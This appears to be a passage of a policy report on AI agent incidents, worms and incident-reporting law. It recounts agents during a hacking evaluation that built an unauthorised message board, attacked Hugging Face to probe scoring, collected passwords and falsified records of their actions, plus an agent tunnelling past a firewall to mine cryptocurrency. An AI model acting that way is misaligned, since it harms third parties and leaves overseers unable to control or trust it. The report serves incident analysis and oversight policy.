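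Symantec classified the activity as LLMjacking, which Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* defines as illegally obtaining access to a language model. The label covers the theft but not the part Symantec's researchers thought was new, that the stolen model directed the attack. They considered none of the techniques novel, but expected that combining them in one agent would let less skilled criminals attack many targets. The case is therefore a good reason to worry about misuse, but it is almost no evidence about unintended goals, because the operators had specified the goal.

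### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, where an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what they could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

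Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. They found that one agent had set up a message board and that about 1,200 agents used it, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

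The agents could already produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring would also check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

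Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' data contained falsified output, all of it in small trials. In a summary published a day later under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

These findings bear on whether a system that can understand what its makers meant would do it, a question the Welchia case could not help answer. Several agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning, in which it called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and gaining access for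 the group.

This is much better evidence of unintended goals than a worm's behavior can be, but the conditions were unusual. The agents most involved were applying an enormous amount of reasoning to tasks that were often impossible, and they were still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. But the reduced safeguards in July can't fully explain the behavior, because agents had been leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training runs since May.

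OpenAI's staff had come across the problem before the break-in and treated it as ordinary security work. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded and took down a shared service that supplied software packages. The Navy also noticed Welchia when too much traffic caused an outage. OpenAI's security team blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and one had built a new board.

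A team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. If they had, they might have looked for the cause of the agents' behavior before restarting the tests. OpenAI partly misdiagnosed the problem, as Alibaba could easily have done, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

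The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm about its research systems. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July. *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI*, an article in the Australian trade publication Information Age, gives the date of the breach as 22 July and reports that some people call that day "Skynet Day". That is probably the date OpenAI's admission reached Australia.

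### Warning shot, marketing or negligence

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because highly capable agents had got around technical controls and taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last such warning. In a conference talk quoted by Cyber Magazine (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security" and said he expected criminals to start using groups of agents in the same way.

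SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for an organisation that trains security specialists, is less impressed. Exposed passwords and unknown software flaws are familiar ways into a database, and the article argues that the most useful lessons are about isolating test systems and preparing for investigations. The new element was that an agent had put the steps together unsupervised. The article also warns that a story about a model escaping and hacking a partner makes the model look powerful, and advises readers to treat it as marketing until an independent source corroborates it.

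That was reasonable advice in July, when OpenAI was the only source on what its agents had been trying to do. Wijk and colleagues have since provided much of the corroboration. They read agents' reasoning directly, took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and reported that they had noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. A company looking for good publicity would also have had little reason to reveal that its staff had seen the message board in May. The SANS author's point about techniques still holds for the individual steps, but it was based on the two July disclosures. OpenAI first described the message board in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and hundreds of agents dividing up an attack among themselves is harder to call mundane.

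The investigation was still far from a full audit. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and could remove confidential information. Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems, which continued until 19 July. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

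California offered a third reading when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The lawsuit treats the incident as a matter of a company's conduct, much as Cornell had treated the Morris worm as a matter of a student's conduct. OpenAI's own account partly supports the state's claim, because staff had seen the warning signs in May. It also helps OpenAI, because the people who restarted the tests apparently did not know what those signs meant.

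The METR and Redwood report can't settle the dispute, because Greenblatt said the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope. The rule from Morris's appeal doesn't fit well either, since it required an intention to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any access to Hugging Face. A claim about safeguards doesn't depend on that intention, because it is about what the company should have prevented.

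The three readings are compatible. Better isolation would have stopped the attack, and a company can be negligent about a danger that is also a warning to others. They differ in which risks would remain if each were acted on. OpenAI rebuilt its systems more securely in early July, but that alone would have left the agents with the habits they picked up in training. OpenAI reported that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It has since promised changes to both training and security.

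### How the databases' rules apply

Under the AI Incident Database's 2026 rules, the Hugging Face break-in is clearly an incident. An editor can identify the agents, the victim and the harm, and it easily passes the but-for test because no person was attacking the company. ROME would probably qualify too, because the mining diverted processors that the team was paying for. All the evidence comes from the team, but the team had little to gain from inventing it.

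The agent that Symantec caught should be classified as an "issue", because no one has confirmed that it harmed anybody. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be a "hazard", the equivalent category. These rules work better than the headlines did, because they put the agent in the lower category even though it has the most frightening name.

The rules depend on someone first identifying the cause correctly. If Alibaba's staff had blamed the alerts on an intruder, an editor would have had no AI system to identify and would have excluded the event along with ordinary worms. Collecting incidents from the news also adds a delay. The ROME paper is dated December 2025 and Axios covered it on 7 March 2026, so a monitor that relies only on news coverage could have missed it for months.

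### Logs, admissions and intelligence

The three incidents suggest that whether people call an agent AI or malware depends at least as much on other factors as on its intelligence.

| | ROME | "Skynet" agent | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the logs? | The developer had both the firewall alerts and the model's logs | Symantec had the instructions and some history | OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face had records of the intrusion |
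| Who spoke first? | The developer | A security company | The victim |
| Was a human criminal behind it? | No | Yes, but nobody has named one | No |
| Did the developer admit the model's part? | Yes | No developer was identified | Yes, five days after the victim's disclosure |
| First label | Ordinary security incident | LLMjacking | Intrusion by an unknown party's AI agent |
| Later label | Rogue AI | Rogue AI, in some headlines | Warning shot, security failure or negligence |

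The best evidence comes from comparing earlier and later accounts of the same incident. Staff first suspected an intruder, then blamed ROME after matching the firewall's records with the model's logs. ROME's intelligence had not changed. Between 16 and 21 July, the public account of the OpenAI incident changed from an attack by somebody's AI to an attack that nobody had ordered, although OpenAI's agents had not become more intelligent.

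The attacker's intelligence had some relevance. According to the SANS author, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events, and it described the attacker as "an autonomous agent framework" before OpenAI said anything. So a victim's own records can sometimes show that an AI was at work, perhaps because an agent that improvises leaves different traces from a program that repeats itself. Hugging Face's records could not show whose AI it was or whether a person had given the order. Finding that out required the agents' instructions and reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

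The record of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh also does not identify the operator. Whether an event is evidence about unintended goals depends on whether a person ordered it, and logs and admissions seem to matter most for finding that out.

OpenAI had records of the message board for weeks before the break-in, but having logs is not enough if nobody connects them. The logs probably matter more than which company spoke first, since Hugging Face's announcement left open the question that OpenAI's answered. An early announcement from a victim may still make it harder for a developer to stay silent. Where no reporting law applies, a developer that recognises its own model in a victim's account can decide whether to say so.

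The involvement of a human criminal did not reliably predict how headlines described an agent. Symantec called the agent's activity a crime because criminals were behind it, yet Fadilpašić's headline called the agent rogue. The most likely explanation is the word "Skynet", which the criminals had chosen. The agent's intelligence doesn't explain the headline, since its only recorded attempts had failed.

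In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) proposes replacing the word "rogue" with four types of activity. Breaking in means getting into someone else's system, which ordinary worms and viruses also do. Breaking out means getting past the limits on the AI's own system. Sourbut considers the other two, full escape and infiltration by an AI acting as an insider, still hypothetical. Under this scheme, the criminals' agent was built to break in, ROME broke out through its tunnel, and OpenAI's agents did both. Sourbut deliberately leaves out why an AI does these things, so the scheme can't distinguish an agent following a criminal's orders from one acting without anyone's orders.

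Three incidents are too few to separate the influence of logs from that of admissions, because Alibaba's team and OpenAI both had logs and made admissions. A case in which a developer had the logs but denied everything would help, as would one in which a victim proved the model's role without the developer's help. The sample is also biased because it includes only incidents in which somebody identified an AI. It would miss any similar event that a security team closed as cryptomining malware, and the number of such events is unknown.

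METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Its proposal would help with agents like ROME, whose developers can read their logs, but would do little about an agent running on an open-weight model on stolen machines, as the Toronto worm did in the laboratory. No company would have that agent's logs or be able to disclose what it did, so investigators would have only what they could recover from the infected machines.

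## Incident reporting laws for AI and for cybersecurity

Incident databases depend largely on what journalists find out and what companies choose to disclose, but a reporting law can require a company to tell the government about an incident. In December 2026 the European Union and California had such laws for AI, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Separate laws cover cyberattacks. A company's duty to report depends first on the kind of system involved under the AI laws, but mainly on the damage or how an intruder got in under the cybersecurity laws. Two worms that did the same damage could therefore come under different laws.

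### What counts as AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, divide the definition into seven elements. A fixed-rule worm arguably meets most of them. It runs on machines, works without human intervention, pursues an objective its author wrote into it and changes the computers it reaches. It doesn't learn after its release, but learning is optional under the guidelines. The worm falls outside the definition because it doesn't infer anything.

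The guidelines exclude software that follows "fixed human-programmed rules" and uses no AI techniques, such as a database that lists everyone who bought a product last month. This clearly excludes PlugX and Shai-Hulud, and probably Boeing's MCAS software, although the OECD's monitor classified MCAS as AI. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

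A worm that planned its attacks without machine learning would be harder to classify. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but they exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position by rules of thumb. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Suppose a worm contained a few hundred rules about networks and a program that chained them together to find a route to its target. A lawyer could cite the guidelines to argue either that the worm was AI or that it wasn't. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL published *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) within days of the February version.

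This uncertainty matters less because the Act doesn't require incident reports for every AI system. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and biometrics, and some safety components of regulated products. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

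In December 2026 this duty probably binds hardly anyone. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members voted on 16 June by 423 to 57 to postpone parts of the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules on high-risk systems in sections 1 to 3 of chapter III will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date seems not to have moved. But section 1 of chapter III determines which systems are high-risk, and until it applies, it is hard to say who the providers in Article 73 are.

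The amendment also changes who receives some of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Commission's AI Office will supervise AI systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The office will receive the serious incident reports for those systems.

Since 2 August 2025, a separate duty has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. Most match Article 73's, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code comes closer to describing a worm than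 any of the other AI rules, because it explicitly counts self-exfiltration as such a breach. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) out of the developer's control.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury"
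- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

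A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including normally sending the office a quarterly summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

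New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, counted from when they have good reason to believe it has happened. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

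Both laws mention loss of control, but neither makes it reportable by itself. Suppose a frontier model escaped and slowed the US Navy's intranet for several days, as Welchia did. If nobody was hurt, the damage was below $1 billion and the model had not deceived its developer, the developer would not have to report it. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". The definition covers severe events reasonably well, but deception is the only high-risk behaviour that a developer must report before it has harmed anybody.

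Reports made under these laws will add little to the public databases. Both states exempt them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. Anonymised annual summaries are due from California starting in 2027 and from New York starting in 2028, but they might give the number of incidents without enough detail for the AI Incident Database to record any of them.

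### What the cybersecurity laws cover

The EU has two main cybersecurity reporting laws that could apply to a worm. NIS2, a directive that member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. They must report any incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make hardware or software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act applies. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*).

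Congress passed the American counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until the cybersecurity agency CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes further public meetings in June 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the White House received the rule for review on 1 October 2026 and still had it on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, so the State Department would have to report Welchia if it reached the department today.

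| Law | Who must report | To whom | First deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations | A national authority or response team | 24 hours | In application, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | A national response team and the EU agency ENISA | 24 hours | Reporting since 11 September 2026 |
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Final rule under review |

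None of these duties depends on how intelligent the attacking program was. Mayer Brown (2024) lists four results that would make an incident reportable under CISA's proposed rule. Three of them count "regardless of cause", as Alston & Bird points out. These are a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network, a serious effect on the safety of operations, and an interruption of business. The fourth, unauthorised access, counts only if it came through a cloud or other service provider or through the supply chain. Shai-Hulud would meet that condition because it arrived in other people's software packages.

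CISA's new reporting form, released in November 2026, has questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A break-in by an AI agent could be reported as hacking, though "insider" might fit better if the agent belonged to the victim. CISA could not tell from either category alone that an AI had been involved.

The Cyber Resilience Act does make an assumption about who is responsible, however, because it defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the owner's permission. That definition fits PlugX, but it is less clear whether it fits an AI agent that nobody told to attack, or a worm like Welchia, whose author may have meant well. Even in those cases, a manufacturer could still have to report a severe incident, because that category includes malicious code getting into a product or its users' systems.

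### Four events under the laws

The table applies these laws to four events. Three resemble past incidents. The exception is the second, in which criminals release a worm like the one from the Toronto laboratory. For the United States, the table assumes that CISA's rule has taken effect in roughly its proposed form.

| Event | Who must report under the AI laws? | Who must report under the cybersecurity laws? | Would an AI regulator see it? |
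|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed-rule package worm, like Shai-Hulud | Nobody | Manufacturers of infected products, to a national response team and ENISA; badly affected essential services, to national authorities; US infrastructure operators, to CISA | No |
| A worm carrying a small open-weight model | Nobody, in practice | The same organisations as for the fixed-rule worm | Only if somebody volunteers a report |
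| A developer's own agent mining cryptocurrency, like ROME | Probably nobody | Probably nobody, unless it seriously disrupts a service | Probably not |
| A frontier model breaking into another company, as at Hugging Face | Arguably the developer, to California, New York (from 2027) and the EU's AI Office | The victim, if the law covers it and the damage is serious enough | Perhaps |

Even for the package worm, the people best placed to report it may have no duty to. The Cyber Resilience Act targets products that companies sell, and many npm maintainers give their code away. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that open-source stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects, must also report to the extent that they are involved in developing the products. But ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes stewards as using the platform only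 "once applicable", which suggests that their duty has not started. The volunteer whose stolen token spread the worm would probably not have to report it, although a company that sold software containing an infected package would.

The worm with a model in it almost certainly qualifies as AI under the Commission's guidelines. It still falls outside the AI laws, because the person who released it is a criminal and the model is too small. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 27% of the EU's threshold and 2.7% of California's. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. The developer of an open-weight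 model might not know that somebody had put it in a worm.

ROME's developer would also have had little to report. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. If a frontier model had done the same thing in California, only the clause on deception could apply, because the mining hurt nobody. Opening a tunnel past a firewall gets around a control, but it is not obviously deceptive. It would also be hard to argue that using a few processors to mine coins demonstrates a greater risk of 50 deaths.

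The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest case to decide. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the known harm was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is again the only one that might apply. It might cover the agents' unauthorised messages and falsified records, although the outside investigators saw little sign of intent to deceive people. The clause exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exemption may not apply. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to file a report. Because the reports are confidential, the public has no right to find out whether it did.

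Faster reporting would not have made much difference in that case. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July 2026 and announced it the next day, before either the EU Code's five-day deadline of 25 July or California's deadline of 4 August. A report on the warning signs that OpenAI staff had noticed in May would have been more useful. Nobody had been hurt by then, so California's definition probably did not require one. OpenAI might have mentioned the signs in the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the state, but only if it had assessed the behaviour as a catastrophic risk.

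### The case for narrow definitions

There are good reasons not to report every worm to an AI regulator. If following fixed rules were enough to make a program AI, nearly all software would qualify, and a company that makes spreadsheet software would have to work out whether it had duties under the AI Act. If the regulator received, say, 20 reports a year about AI systems and 5,000 about ordinary malware, only one in 251 would concern AI, and staff might well miss those. The teams that already receive malware reports are also better at helping victims remove malware.

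Companies complain most about having to report the same event several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says that one incident at a utility can require reports to several US agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Duplicate reporting was among the main subjects of comments on CISA's proposal, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, another Wiley article. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The EU has the same problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that many manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act also have to report under NIS2.

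Lawmakers have tried to limit duplicate reporting. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* explains that a company could skip the report to CISA if it already had to give another federal agency much the same information at about the same time and the two agencies had an agreement to share it. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. Article 73 reduces what some providers must report when other EU laws already impose equivalent duties.

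These are strong arguments against making a company file a second report, but much weaker ones against having one agency forward a report to another. They also support a narrow definition of AI better than the other limits in these laws. The definition excludes only the first of the four events in the table. The second and third involve AI by any reasonable standard, but they are excluded because of the size of the model, the stage of development or the lack of a death. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that legislators may then need to act. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which would have excluded the early warnings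 at OpenAI.

### Proposals to connect the two systems

Laws in California and New York already let state offices pass reports of AI incidents to other parts of government, which could include cybersecurity agencies. Neither law provides for sending information the other way, so a cybersecurity agency that received a report about an AI-driven worm would have to decide for itself whether to tell the states.

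The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and should make AI incident records easier to compare across countries and databases. It would not cover ordinary worms, because it applies only to AI incidents as the OECD defines them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and the data protection rules. This would mainly combine cybersecurity and privacy reporting, so it would save companies time but would not necessarily give the AI Office more information.

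Another proposal relies on voluntary sharing. Industries such as banking and energy have long had information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies warn one another about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI security threats, under the Department of Homeland Security. Such a centre could circulate a warning about a worm whether or not the worm met a legal definition, so it would be a better place than a regulator to report the Toronto worm and perhaps Shai-Hulud. It would be less useful for incidents that companies prefer to keep quiet, because members choose what to share.

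Companies also want legal protection when they share such information, and a 2015 US law provides it. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that associations of infrastructure operators had asked Congress to renew the law for ten years. They cited the danger from AI as a reason to renew a law that covers cyberattacks in general.

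Reporting laws help people learn from runaway programs but do not stop them. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That definition would have fitted the OpenAI agents' behaviour in May better than SB 53's does, because it required neither an injury nor deception.

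The off-switch requirement would have covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. This was a sensible limit, because a company cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The requirement would therefore not have applied to a worm like the one in Toronto once the worm had left the laboratory. To remove it, the authorities would need a way to reach each infected machine and legal permission to change what was on it, as the French police and the FBI did with PlugX.

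## Whether the label on an incident changes what people learn

Under reporting laws, reports of an ordinary worm and of an AI agent's break-in go to different offices, and databases and newspapers separate them similarly. This separation does harm only if someone fails to learn something because of it. To blame the label, one would have to find a lesson that people missed because they called an event malware. No one seems to have tested this directly. But research in other fields shows that the description of an event can change what people do about it, even when they agree on the facts.

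### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and only the manager whose mission failed got a significantly different rating.

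Their next experiments tested whether near misses make people take more risks. In one, all participants saw the same data on failures, but one group also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described the task in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for Harvard Business Review. Participants steered a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely, with a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels if they drove on. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of those who learned this drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

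The people who drove on may have been reasonable. If a storm wrecks the wheels 40% of the time, a rover would survive three storms in a row only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so surviving three is some evidence that the forecast exaggerates the danger. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. In the rover task, both groups knew that the risk was 40%, but the group that had read about earlier luck was more comfortable with it.

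Experts seem susceptible to this too. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later experiments on flood insurance and hurricane evacuation, with members of the public and professional risk analysts. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, or none, and were less willing to evacuate.

How a near miss affects people depends on how they interpret it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people take as a sign that they can cope, from a "vulnerable" one, in which they see how close the disaster came. People who had information about the vulnerable kind were more likely to take precautions. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who read about an earlier near miss with no damage took fewer precautions than those who read about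 one with obvious damage or about no near miss. Their general optimism had risen, but their appetite for risk had not changed. In a 2012 study, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin call people's underestimate of the danger after a near miss "illegitimate" because only chance prevented the disaster (abstract in Schneier on Security, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015).

These results apply only loosely to worms. The experiments varied what people read about luck and damage, but not the name of the technology. Each participant made one decision, usually an imaginary one, whereas many people help decide a company's safety policy. People can also behave differently outside an experiment. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which missed South Carolina after people had evacuated. The study found that this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions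 about the second hurricane.

*What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that Peter Madsen studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that near misses were more likely to appear in reports when NASA emphasised safety over other goals. An organisation's priorities can therefore affect whether an event is labelled at all.

The research probably applies best to incidents that a security team resolves without lasting damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff repaired an overloaded service, which seemed to solve the problem. A resolved outage is easy to read as a resilient near miss, but the agents attacked Hugging Face a week after the repair.

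Testing the effect of a label directly would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give AI developers an account of the worm that got out of control at PARC, tell half of them that it came from a computer security archive and the other half that it came from a collection of control failures, and ask what each would change in a system that launches copies of itself. That worm would suit the test better than a recent attack, because nobody disputes whether it contained AI. For a recent attack, the labels "AI" and "malware" would imply different causes, so participants would be right to respond to them differently.

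### Blame, disasters and categories

Labels also affect who has to act. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people fight over the cause of a problem because the cause determines who is responsible. Stone sorted explanations by whether someone directed the action and intended the result. Her "inadvertent" category covers deliberate acts with unintended results, including carelessness. If nobody directed the event or intended its result, it is an accident, and her examples include the weather and machines that run amok.

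Under this scheme, calling something an AI failure can hide a lesson as easily as calling it malware. A headline about a "rogue" agent makes the event sound more like an accident for which nobody is to blame. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in treats it more as carelessness, because the state alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen it. The Morris worm fits "inadvertent" well if Spafford was right that its author misjudged how fast it would grow, but the court did not need to decide whether he had.

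In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined which disasters lead to new policy. Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at the same time. One of the book's cases is TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people. Many people suspected a bomb, and within three months Congress had passed new aviation security measures. Investigators concluded in 2000 that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. American regulators did not require airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable until 2008.

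The wrong explanation thus quickly led to security measures that addressed a different problem. Those measures may have been worth having anyway, and investigators still found the real cause because they recovered most of the aircraft and kept investigating. An equivalent investigation of a software failure needs logs, such as those Alibaba's team had for ROME.

Birkland's earlier book, *After Disaster* (1997), suggests another reason why people learn more from some events than from others. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready when an earthquake struck, while hurricanes had no comparable group. Computer security soon had such a group after 1988, first CERT and later an entire industry, but its members mostly wanted faster patches and better warnings. No similar group was ready to ask how to limit a program that copies itself with its owners' permission.

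*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, provides the strongest support for the idea that categories hide things. It describes a list of nursing tasks that researchers in Iowa drew up because hospital records left out much of what nurses did. The list made this work visible, but also easier for managers to monitor and cut. Adding worms to AI records might have similarly mixed effects. Security records preserve the flaw a worm exploited and the files it left behind, but often omit how its limits failed. Including worms in AI records would make those failures easier to find, though regulators might then start to ask whether the duties in AI law apply to ordinary software.

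So a label can direct attention and money to the wrong remedy. The history of worms offers only weak support for the stronger claim that a label blocks learning. "Security" was the right label for the lesson about patching, but the Navy was still slow to patch in 2003.

### What GovAI took from past worms

GovAI's 2026 report on AI-enabled worms, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, is a good place to look for lessons about worms that have been applied to AI. Halstead and Righetti examine how much more damage worms would do if AI helped more people write what they call elite exploits. These are attacks that take control of a machine remotely, need no mistake by its user, and work on more than 10 million systems.

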